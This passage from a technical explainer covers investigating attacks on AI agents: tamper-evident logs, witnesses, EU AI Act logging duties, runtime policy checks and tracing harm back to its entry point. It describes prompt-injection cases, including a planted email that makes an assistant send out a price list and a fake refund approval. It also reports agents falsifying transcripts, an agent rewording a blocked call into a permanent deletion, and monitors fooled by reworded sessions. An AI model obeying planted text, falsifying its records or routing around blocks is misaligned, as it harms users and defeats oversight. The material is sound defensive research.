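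Kernel recorders can also lose many of the events they are meant to capture. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, tested several open-source systems under heavy load. The four that built provenance graphs lost 90% to 100% of their records in most workloads. CamFlow added 45% to processing time in the file test and 55% in the network test, and still lost about 95% of the records in both. Another system, eAudit, lost none, partly because it writes events out as a stream without building a graph. An investigator should not treat a missing event as proof that nothing happened unless the company has tested its recorder under a similar load.

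A malicious program can mislead some recorders by changing a file name after the recorder has copied it but before the kernel uses it. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of 407 Linux system calls take at least one argument that a program could change this way. Recording at the kernel's later security checks gives better protection. AgentSight and AgentLoupe both attach probes to system calls, so this weakness could affect them, but neither evaluation tested it.

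Privacy depends on what a tool captures as well as where it runs. AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy prompts from the encryption library even if a developer has configured the application not to record them. These copies need the same access controls as any other store of prompts. Agent-Warden does not capture prompt text, but its records still show which programs and files people used.

Application tracing can work on any operating system, but developers may have to update it whenever an agent framework changes. Zheng and colleagues expect system interfaces to change more slowly. However, kernel tools have stricter system requirements. AgentLoupe's message scanning needs Linux 5.17 or later, and its probes have to match the agent's encryption library. CamFlow needs a modified kernel. By default, only privileged users can load eBPF programs, so customers of a hosted service may not be able to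 use tools that rely on them.

Kernel recording is most useful on machines where agents can run commands or leave files for other programs. A company still needs application traces to identify the user and the agent, and to follow work onto other machines. It can reliably connect the two kinds of record by logging the trace ID with the process ID and start time whenever the runtime starts a command. It then needs to match records by time only for commands that the runtime failed to record.

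## Making records tamper-evident and keeping them

An investigator who has connected the application and kernel records also needs to know that nobody has changed them. An agent that can run commands may be able to access the files that log its own activity, and so may an attacker who takes over the machine. Cryptography can make a log *tamper-evident*, which means that a later check can detect changes. It cannot prevent someone from deleting the log, as Schneier and Kelsey (1998) point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Preventing deletion takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a printer.

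### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each record's hash (its short fingerprint) also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is record number *i*, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".

Suppose a database tool logs how many prices it returned in each of five calls: 12, 7, 450, 3 and 15. To keep the arithmetic short, let H multiply the previous hash by 37, add the new record and keep the last three digits, starting from h₀ = 1. The first hash is 37 × 1 + 12 = 49. The second is 820, the last three digits of 37 × 49 + 7 = 1,820. Later, the attacker who took the 450 prices changes the third record to 4.

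| Record | Original value | Original hash | Value after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 049 | 12 | 049 |
| 2 | 7 | 820 | 7 | 820 |
| 3 | 450 | 790 | 4 | 344 |
| 4 | 3 | 233 | 3 | 731 |
| 5 | 15 | 636 | 15 | 062 |

If the attacker changes only the third record, anyone who recalculates the third hash gets 344, but the log contains 790. If the attacker also replaces 790 with 344, the fourth hash no longer matches. Deleting the third record is also detectable, because the fourth hash would then have to be 343.

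This toy function is far too weak for real use. Changing 450 to 1,450, for example, would leave every hash the same. A real function such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Even with a strong function, an attacker who controls the whole log can replace the last three hashes with 344, 731 and 062. The log then passes every internal check, because the formula is public and uses no secret. The attacker could also cut off the last two records, since the first three form a valid chain on their own. To detect either change, an investigator has to know from a source outside the log that it had five records and ended in 636.

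### Keys, signatures and witnesses

Schneier and Kelsey's solution adds a secret key that changes with every record:

1. Before the first record, the logging machine shares a key with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For each record, it uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the latest hash in the chain.
3. It hashes the key to make the next one, then erases the old key.

An attacker who takes over after the fifth record finds only the sixth key. Nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover the third key, so the attacker cannot make a valid code for a changed third record. The trusted machine can check every code because it knows the first key. It can also detect missing records at the end of the log, because the attacker has no key for a replacement fourth record.

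The attacker can write anything in the sixth record and those after it. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful attacker might log a fake break-in hours after the real one. Investigators would then find an intact log that gives the wrong time for the break-in.

Digital signatures have a similar weakness. The logging machine usually holds the signing key, so an attacker who controls the machine can sign the altered chain. Signatures are more useful once someone else has a copy of them. If a company signs 636 as the last hash of its five records and later signs 062 for the same five, anyone with both signatures can prove that the records changed.

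A *witness* is an outside party that keeps such copies. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, describes how a witness could work for agent records. At regular intervals, the company signs a *checkpoint* that contains the log's length, a hash that summarises all its records, and the same two values from the previous checkpoint. The witness countersigns only if the new log extends the last one it accepted. It never receives the records themselves. The company must declare the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so a missing checkpoint is itself a warning.

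Records are unprotected until the next checkpoint. In the price-list attack, the assistant called the email tool at 09:14:10. If the company's next checkpoint was at 09:20, anyone who controlled the log had almost six minutes to rewrite that record. Mih's draft bars companies from claiming that records newer than the last witnessed checkpoint are stronger than those in an unwitnessed log. It also does not count a witness that the company runs itself.

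A dishonest company could show different histories to different witnesses. The specification *tlog cosignature* therefore lets readers require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they trust a log. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that witnesses can also compare what they received.

### Merkle trees

To check one old record against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to process every record in between. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. The five records from the database tool would form this tree:

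```
             root
            /    \
           k      e
         /   \    |
        f     g   15
       / \   / \
      a   b c   d
      |   | |   |
     12   7 450 3
```

To prove that the third record is 450, the company supplies *d*, *f* and *e*. The auditor hashes 450 to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *g*, combines *f* with *g* to get *k*, and combines *k* with *e*. If the result matches the root that the witness holds, the record is unchanged. This is called an *inclusion proof*.

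A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains a shorter one. An auditor who checked the log when it had four records already has *k*, which was then the root. The company supplies *e*, and the auditor combines the two. If the result is the new root, the first four records have not changed.

The proofs stay short because each new level doubles the number of records a tree can hold, so a log of 80 million records needs 27 levels. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a prototype that needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen record was in a log of that size, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The prototype processed 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if the signing was done elsewhere.

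The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Site owners can search the logs for certificates that nobody at their company requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) define the tree and both kinds of proof in *RFC 9162*. They warn that a log's operator can evade the audits by showing different versions of the log to different clients, so users have to trust the operator. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, says newer logs based on this design protect better against such split views.

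A company cannot publish its agents' prompts in a public log, so in Mih's design it sends out only checkpoints. Someone still has to check them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log operator who knows that nobody will audit a particular commitment can safely alter the records it covers. Their design needs at least one honest auditor, so hash-chained storage gives a company little protection if nobody verifies it.

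### What an intact log proves

The table shows what a witnessed log would reveal in six situations.

| What happened | Would checking the log reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changed a record after a witnessed checkpoint | Yes |
| Someone deleted a record after a witnessed checkpoint | Yes |
| Someone changed a record before the next checkpoint | Not from the checkpoints alone |
| The component wrote a false record | No |
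| The component never recorded the event | No |
| An attacker took over the component | Changes to records already witnessed, but not false new ones |

Mih states that witnessing is not evidence that a record is true. It also cannot show that the company has no second log. A witness could have checkpointed all five logs in the price-list attack, and every check would have passed.

Tamper evidence is most useful when a dispute is about whether someone altered the log afterwards. An administrator accused of hiding a mistake can show that the records have not changed since a witness saw them at the time. To check whether the records were complete and accurate to begin with, investigators need another source to compare them with.

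### Recording outside the agent's reach

METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Even a few false passages matter, because an investigator who has only the transcript cannot tell which ones are false. A hash chain added after the agent has written the transcript would preserve the false passages along with the true ones.

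The recorder should run where the agent cannot change it. Schneier and Kelsey recommend sending each entry to a trusted machine as soon as it is created, if the connection is fast and reliable. The agent's machine needs permission only to add entries there, not to read, change or delete them. The administrators who run the agent should not control the trusted machine, because one stolen administrator account could then alter both the agent and its records.

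A protected store still depends on what the sender puts in it. An agent that controls its own runtime could send false entries to the best-protected archive. Companies should also record the same activity from places that the agent does not control:

- The model service can record what it received and what it returned.
- The tool gateway can record the calls that reached it.
- The kernel can record processes and files, unless the agent has enough privileges to turn off the recorder.
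- A firewall can record connections, even if it cannot read their encrypted contents.
- An outside service can record what finally happened there.

Suppose the firewall recorded an outgoing connection at 11:00 that does not appear in the runtime's log. By comparing the two logs, an investigator can see where to look, which would not have been possible with either log alone. The investigator still has to find out which log is wrong and whether the cause was an attack or a fault. Two copies of the runtime's log would have matched, so copies do not count as separate vantage points.

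Components can also protect one another's logs. In a design that Schneier and Kelsey call a *hash lattice*, machines regularly exchange their latest hashes and write them into their own logs. If the mail gateway, runtime and tool gateway did this every few minutes, someone who wanted to change an old runtime record would also have to change the other two logs. The exchange also helps investigators establish the order of events. If the mail gateway's log contains a hash from the runtime, everything the hash covers must have happened before the gateway logged it, whatever the two machines' clocks showed.

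### Permanent records and private text

Each additional recorder may create another copy of what people typed. Prompts can contain passwords, medical details or unpublished accounts, and retrieved documents often contain information about people who never used the agent. An administrator can delete such text from an ordinary database, but deleting it from a hash chain breaks the chain, as deleting the third price record did.

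The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies from keeping identifiable personal data for longer than its purpose requires. It also lets people demand erasure in some circumstances, but not when, for example, the company is legally required to keep the data or needs it for legal claims. A company may therefore have good grounds to keep the records of one incident, but those grounds would not cover every prompt it has received.

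Software can remove passwords and other access credentials before it writes a record. If it deletes them, an investigator may be unable to tell which credential leaked. Replacing each secret with the same label each time it appears, such as "credential 14", hides the secret but still shows where it appeared. This works only for secrets that the software recognises, and a filter that removes too much could also delete evidence such as a planted instruction.

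The company can put the text in an ordinary store and write only its hash to the permanent log. Deleting the text then leaves the chain intact, as in Mih's design. But a hash does not hide text that someone can guess, because they can hash each guess and compare. A computer that tries a billion hashes a second could test all 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds.

To prevent this, the company can add a long random value, called a *salt*, to each text before hashing it and delete the salt together with the text. But this makes logs harder to join. With different salts, the attachment in the price-list attack would no longer have the same hash as the internal document. The company can restore these matches by using one secret key for all its hashes, but then it has to protect the key, and outside companies without the key still can't match anything.

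If the log is encrypted, the company can erase its contents without changing the chain by destroying the key. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry with its own key and calculate the chain from the encrypted entries, so an auditor can verify the log without reading it. The trusted machine can also give an investigator the keys to only some types of entry.

Their keys are not suited to erasure, however. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first one, so deleting a single entry's key achieves nothing while the first key exists. A company that wants to erase entries separately has to generate an independent random key for each entry or each person. One key per person makes erasure requests easy to answer, but a single email can concern several people. The company also has to find every backup of the key and every decrypted copy, including those in monitoring products and investigators'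 notes.

All these methods eventually remove evidence. Once the text or its key is gone, an investigator can prove that a record existed at a given point in the log but not what it contained. The company should therefore be able to suspend deletion for records that may belong to an incident. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to do this in a Merkle tree. Each record can carry a flag such as "important", and the tree's hashes cover the flags. The company can later delete unflagged records and prove that it deleted no flagged ones. However, someone has to set the flag when the record is written, and the first email in an attack may look unimportant then.

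### When the model provider deletes its copy

A model provider's log can provide an independent record of what an agent received, but the provider decides how long to keep it, subject to its contract with the customer. Some providers offer contracts under which they store no prompts. This protects confidential text but removes one of the few records that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

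Suppose the provider deletes prompts after 30 days and the company keeps its own records for six months. An agent saves a planted instruction in March and follows it in May. By then the provider has deleted the March prompt, so the response ID in the company's log no longer points to a stored prompt, and only the company's own copy remains. If a witness received a checkpoint in March, the company can at least prove that it has not altered that copy since.

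Investigators should ask providers and outside services to preserve their records as soon as they suspect an attack. A company can prepare by listing how long each component keeps its records. The shortest of these periods limits how far back it can reconstruct the full chain of events.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for *high-risk* systems. These include AI for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The *provider* develops the system or puts its name on it, and the *deployer* uses it professionally.

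| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months |

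Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, logged events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is sold, and let deployers monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs in Articles 19 and 26.

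These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in regulated products, they now apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and came into force three days later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new high-risk deadlines first among the changes that companies should prioritise.

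Many agents fall outside the high-risk category. Dana's assistant probably does, since answering suppliers' emails is not a listed use. These three articles would then not require her company to log anything, though other laws or its contracts may still require it to keep records.

### Do the rules require records that can be joined?

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not mention shared identifiers, trace context or a common clock. If a system's five components each kept a separate log for six months, with no reliable way to connect the logs, the provider could still reasonably argue that it had complied. The best counterargument is that Article 12 calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. If nobody can follow a decision through a system's several services, a regulator could conclude that the system lacks this traceability.

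The retention duties also cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. If an agent uses another company's email service, the deployer does not have to obtain that service's log. The three articles do not require hash chains or witnesses either, so logs that an administrator could rewrite without detection might satisfy them.

Technical standards may supply some of this detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the final draft of standard 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Its abstract does not mention linking records across components. A common information model would help investigators interpret logs from different suppliers, but would not by itself link those logs.

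Two standards related to Article 12 were still unfinished in June 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had reached public enquiry. The companion is planned for publication on 30 May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*), and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, 2025). On that schedule, companies would have less than six months between the second publication and the first high-risk deadline.

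Until a law or standard is more specific, a company that needs to join its records with a supplier's has to arrange this in their contract, which could require the supplier to log the incoming trace ID, keep the matching records for a stated period and hand them over during an investigation.

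## Checks that need the whole trace

Once investigators have joined the records and know that nobody has altered them, they can look for suspicious emails. They can also write a rule that states what the company permits and have a program check each trace against it.

A rule that fits the price-list case is: *every external action must have an authorisation from an entitled person that covers its data and its recipient, and untrusted content alone may not have chosen the recipient.* In pseudocode:

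```
for each action A that sends data outside the company:
    if A's data, its recipient, the recipient's source
       or the authorisation records are missing:
        report "cannot tell"
    else:
        grants = authorisations valid at the time of A,
                 from people entitled to give them
        if no grant covers both A's data and A's recipient:
            report "not authorised"
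        if every source of the recipient is untrusted:
            report "untrusted content chose the recipient"
```

The outbound mail record from the morning of the attack contains the recipient's address and a file hash that matches the price list. The transaction token shows that Dana authorised only a reply to Northway about order 5512, so the program reports "not authorised". In the assistant's input, the address appears only in Northway's email, which has an origin label marking it as untrusted, so the program also reports that the recipient's address came from untrusted content.

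On the morning of the joint bid, the token covers the price list and Northway, and Northway's address comes from the company's supplier directory, so the program reports nothing.

Each half of the rule catches attacks that the other would miss. If the planted passage had asked for the price list to go to Northway's usual address, the recipient would have been Dana's choice, and only the missing authorisation for the file would have revealed the attack. If Dana had a standing authorisation to send price lists to any supplier, a passage naming another supplier's address would pass the authorisation test, and only the source of the address would reveal the attack.

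"Cannot tell" has to be a separate result, because a missing approval record does not prove that nobody approved the action.

### Tests on recorded agent runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured what happens when approval records are missing. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out, and checked them against recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

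AgentDojo's users give one instruction at the start and can't approve later steps. Its recordings therefore contain no approvals, and the rules flagged every action of a risky kind. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must ask before they change anything, Kekatos and colleagues found the user's permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recordings. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so researchers can't use it to measure how many the rules would catch.

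A more specific rule did better. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues required every payment to go to a payee *p* who already appeared in the account data:

□ ∀*p* (transfer(*p*) → ♦ known_payee(*p*))

Here □ means "at every point in the trace", ∀*p* means "for every payee", and ♦ means "at this point or an earlier one". Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so the rule flagged just five fewer of them.

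An attacker can defeat this rule by making a payee look familiar. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that resembled an entry in the account data, the rule passed 94% of the payments it had flagged before. They fixed this by treating a payee as known only if a lookup by the agent had returned the name. None of the planted lines then worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates did not change. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

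### How AGATE checks authority and data

*AGATE* presents a system that applies such checks while an agent is working. Ordinary code makes every decision, using four mechanisms:

- **Trust root.** The company that operates the agent declares the permitted tools, protected files and trusted destinations outside the conversation. The only other source of authority is an approval event from the program that runs the agent. A document that claims "the user has approved this" has no effect.
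- **Consumable authorisations.** An approval applies to one session and one exact tool call. By default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses, and a call with a different recipient needs a new approval. The operator can also authorise actions in advance, with limits on the number of uses and the amounts.
- **Source registration.** AGATE stores fingerprints of short pieces of the text that the agent reads, along with their source. When a call would cross a protected boundary, AGATE looks for the same pieces in the outgoing data.
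- **Effect ledger.** AGATE groups requests by what they affect, such as a file or a web address. A second request with the same target needs another approval, even if the agent has changed the content.

Suppose an agent reads a maintenance guide with instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public internet record. The value is an access credential. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but AGATE can find the credential in the outgoing call and trace it to the file.

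### What AGATE's tests found

*AGATE* includes 153 attack-chain records: 76 from incidents and studies, 49 that test ways of delivering an attack, and 28 added to cover more kinds of attack. Each record documents an attempt and the agent's response, which may have been a refusal, so the total is not a count of successful or blocked attacks. Many tests ran without AGATE to see what agents would do. In the delivery tests, agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the text revealed its purpose and in 23 of 52 when the text looked routine. The two groups used different scenarios, so the wording may not explain the difference.

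The evidence on AGATE's protection comes mainly from 12 business scenarios, such as issuing refunds and cleaning up a mailbox. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record its findings, the agent made the expected tool call in all 12. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, it made the call in two, and one of those calls was a legitimate message. These results do not give a rate of attacks prevented, because the platforms themselves also differed and making the expected call does not always mean that an attack succeeded.

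The checks that intervened depended on what the operator had allowed. These are the denials on DeepSeek Harness for the same 12 scenarios:

| Tools allowed in advance | Denied for lack of authority | Denied because of the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tools in every scenario | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| A minimal list for each scenario | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| None | 11 | 8 | 19 |

In the refund scenario, a planted note claims that the user has approved certain refunds indefinitely. When no tools were allowed in advance, AGATE denied the refund because no real authorisation existed. If the operator had broadly allowed the refund tool, the authority check would have passed and only the data check could have stopped the refund. One attack can produce several denials, so the setting with the most denials is not necessarily the safest.

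**Wrongful denials.** AGATE issued eight denials across six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five blocked the legitimate reuse of content, two came from confusing files with similar names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. An agent that summarises or reformats a file has to copy some of its text, which can produce the same match as a theft. *AGATE* does not report how many tasks failed as a result of the denials.

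The developers removed four other false denials by checking only the parts of a command that could transmit data. Until then, AGATE had also checked the agent's descriptions of its commands, which often repeated what the agent had just read.

**Reconstruction.** The developers ran 63 scenarios twice on each of two platforms, for a total of 252 runs. They rebuilt the event graph from the stored records and compared it with the graph AGATE built during the run. The graphs agreed for all 63 scenarios on both platforms. The stored records therefore give a consistent result, but an event missing from them would be missing from both graphs. For the 53 scenarios with a list of expected stages, AGATE recorded 334 of 376 stages on one platform and 328 on the other. In a separate deployment, an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished left no record of its own.

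In the mailbox scenario, AGATE denied a call because of its data. The agent then rewrote the parameters and called the permanent-deletion tool, and AGATE allowed that call. The tool was simulated, so no email was lost. Matching shorter pieces of text might catch some rewritten content, but it would also flag more legitimate reuse.

### Attacks spread over many sessions

AGATE's effect ledger covers one session, but an attacker can divide an attack among many. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared three ways to detect such attacks. All three used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

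- The **per-session judge** reads each session alone and raises an alarm if any one of them breaks the agent's policy.
- The **full-log correlator** reads the users' messages from all the sessions together, in order.
- The **bounded-memory method** keeps up to 50 messages that differ most from examples of permitted behaviour and gives only those to the model. If the memory is full, it merges similar messages.

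The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios, 14 ordinary harmless ones and 14 harmless ones that resemble attacks. Azarafrooz also made a harder version in which another model, Claude Opus 4.7, reworded the sessions that the judge had flagged. Claude could try up to six times to get a session past the judge, but had to keep details such as file paths and web addresses.

| Method | Original attacks detected | Reworded attacks detected | False alarms, ordinary scenarios | False alarms, attack-like scenarios |
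|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log correlator | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Bounded memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The judge was bound to do worse on sessions reworded to deceive it. The full-log correlator also did worse, catching ten fewer attacks, which is more surprising because the rewording was not designed to fool it. It caught five of the 12 attacks that the judge missed, but missed six that the judge caught. Missing text did not cause the losses, since no log filled more than 14.8% of the model's input limit. Azarafrooz attributes them to harmless messages that obscured the attack and to rewording that presented each step as authorised work.

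Judging sessions separately can therefore miss an attack, but giving a model every session at once does not reliably fix the problem. Joining the logs can also create a new risk, because messages that look harmless alone can combine into an instruction to the model that reads them, such as an order to ignore earlier warnings. A fixed rule in ordinary code avoids this risk because it cannot follow instructions in the log.

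The bounded-memory method did best, probably because it selected and reordered messages or because the model received different instructions. The size limit probably didn't matter, since the attack scenarios had only 22 to 40 messages each and a memory with room for 50 would never have filled up. The benchmark is also small, and Azarafrooz warns that the uncertainty ranges of the three methods overlap and that other companies' models might behave differently.

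The full-log correlator read about 2.8 million tokens for the 54 scenarios, or roughly 51,000 each. Bounded memory limits how many messages the model reads, however long the log becomes. Running a check after every message could still be expensive. Model services save money by reusing work on the unchanged beginning of an input, but on average only 44% of the memory's ordered list stayed unchanged from one check to the next.

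Two other studies also support combining sessions. Mehta, Selvanayagam and Lam (2026) built the *FragBench* benchmark from 24 real attack campaigns, rewording the pieces to get past a judge that read them one at a time. As intended, that judge did little better than chance. Seven detectors that used connections between sessions scored 0.88 to 0.96 on F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

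Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a model. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. At ten to one, the new monitor caught more than 80%. It added very little delay for about 99% of requests.

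### Why most alarms are false

In practice, attacks may be much rarer than one conversation in 100. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 traces, of which 10 contain attacks, and a rule that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless traces:

- real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the rule raises no alarm on 99.9% of harmless traces. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only to about 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.00095%, or one in 105,000 harmless traces. At the 29.3% false-alarm rate that Kekatos and colleagues measured for their general rules, the company would get about 293,000 false alarms.

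Overlooking how rare attacks are is called the *base-rate fallacy*. Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that people in the field still don't clearly understand how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They later identified the base rate as the cause, but still preferred to have analysts sort through false alarms rather than adjust the detector and risk missing real attacks.

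A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless traces that the first rule flagged. About nine real alarms and ten false ones would remain, so nearly half would be real. But if both checks rely on the same wrong origin label, the second will remove few false alarms.

The numbers change a lot after an incident. Suppose the price list has leaked, 200 traces show someone opening it, and one of those traces contains the attack. The same rule would produce 0.95 real alarms and 0.2 false ones on average, so about 83% of alarms would be real. Even a rule that wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless traces would leave only about 58 harmless traces to read.

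### Blocking actions or only diagnosing them

The best reason to block at run time is that nobody can take back an email once an outsider has read it. In the AgentDojo recordings, the general rules flagged 52.4% of successful attacks before the final harmful call and another 17.7% at that call. Blocking flagged calls could in principle have interrupted about 70% of these attacks. But the recordings cannot show whether the agent, once blocked, would have tried another way, as the agent did in AGATE's mailbox scenario.

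According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

Blocking can still be worthwhile when only a small share of alarms are real. In the million-trace example, the company would block about 105 harmless tasks for each attack it stopped. If an employee could clear each one in five minutes, clearing them would take about nine hours of work per attack. That would be worthwhile to protect a confidential price list, but not if each wrongful block delayed an urgent payment or stopped a long task overnight.

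This estimate assumes that employees read the requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that approval has become a habit. If Dana approves the price-list email without reading the prompt, the block achieves nothing. Her approval also leaves a record that she authorised the email, which could mislead an investigator.

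Anthropic's alternative is to use a model to decide which actions to block. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, which cites Anthropic's own tests, the system missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic. At that rate, it would wrongly block 4,000 of every million harmless actions.

If a company uses the rules only for diagnosis, a false alarm takes some of an investigator's time but does not interrupt anyone's work. The investigator can also wait for late records, correct a wrong label and run the rule again. A run-time check has to use whatever information has arrived, and someone has to choose what happens if the check itself fails. In AGATE's tests on DeepSeek Harness, a failed check blocked the call. Blocking is safer against attacks, but a fault in the checking software could stop all the agents' work.

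Kekatos and colleagues consider their general rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking. Wang and colleagues would base the choice on risk and use run-time checks for tools that can do serious damage. The price-list rule could reasonably be used for blocking when an internal file is about to leave the company and all the necessary records are available. If the result is "cannot tell", the company could hold the most sensitive files and let other messages through with a flag for later review.

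*AgentLTL* (2026) presents a language in which the same rule can check old traces or control a running agent. A company can therefore run a new rule on several months of past traces, count the harmless tasks it would have stopped, and turn on blocking only if that number is acceptable.

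## Working back from the harm to its entry point

A company usually learns of an attack from its last step, such as a flagged trace or a leaked file. Investigators then have to work backward to the *entry point*, the event or function call through which the harmful content first entered the system. From there, they look for everything else the content reached.

| Step | What it takes in | What it produces |
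|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the records | The first alarm or complaint | Copies with hashes, and a list of what was already gone |
| 2. Fix the harmful effect | The alarm and the copies | One event, with its time and identifier |
| 3. Trace causes backward | That event | Earlier events that could have affected it |
| 4. Match the logs | Identifiers, hashes, accounts and times | Links between records, each with a grade |
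| 5. Order the events | Linked records and estimates of clock error | A sequence, with any uncertain order marked |
| 6. Find the entry point | The sequence | The first event that brought in the harmful content |
| 7. Trace forward | The entry point | Other sessions, files and memory items that it reached |

Steps 3 to 5 repeat, because each new link gives the investigator another record to search from.

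### Preserving the records and fixing the effect

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators to start with whatever will disappear soonest. The text the runtime assembled for the model may exist for only a moment unless something saved it. Document stores last longer but keep changing, so investigators should take a snapshot of them and of the system's configuration. They should also record the exact model version, which they will need to rerun the task.

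In the price-list case, an administrator should move Northway's email to where no assistant can read it and keep a copy. Deleting the email would also stop other people's assistants from reading it, but might destroy the only record of the attack's text.

The investigator has to start from an effect that can be looked up, such as outgoing message `o9005`, sent at 09:14:12 with the price list attached. "A data leak" is too vague. King and Chen, in *Backtracking Intrusions*, call such a starting point a *detection point*. It has a time limit, the earliest time by which the investigator knows the harm had occurred.

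### Following the causes backward

King and Chen's tool BackTracker reads its log from the end towards the beginning and keeps a list of relevant items. The same method works on the price-list records:

1. The list starts with message `o9005` and a limit of 09:14:12.
2. At 09:14:11 the runtime fetched a delivery calendar. Nothing on the list depends on the runtime yet, so the search skips this event.
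3. At 09:14:10 the runtime called the email tool, which led to the message. The runtime joins the list with a limit of 09:14:10.
4. At 09:14:09 the model service returned response `m302` to the runtime, so the response joins the list.
5. At 09:14:03 the retrieval service returned Northway's email and the price list, so both of them join too.

The calendar is not on the list because it arrived after the runtime had made the call. Everything on the list could have affected the message, but the method does not show which items did.

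To move from one log to the next, the investigator should use the strongest join key that the two logs share. From strongest to weakest, the usual ones are:

- **An identifier that one component issued and the other recorded**, such as a parent span ID or a message number.
- **A content hash.** It shows that two files are the same, but 30 employees may have attached that file to 30 messages on the same day.
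- **A credential**, such as the account that the assistant uses for every employee.
- **Time alone**, which left about 80 candidate calls in the earlier example.

Weak keys can identify a message when combined. If only one message that day both had the price list's hash and went to that outside address, the hash and address together identify it.

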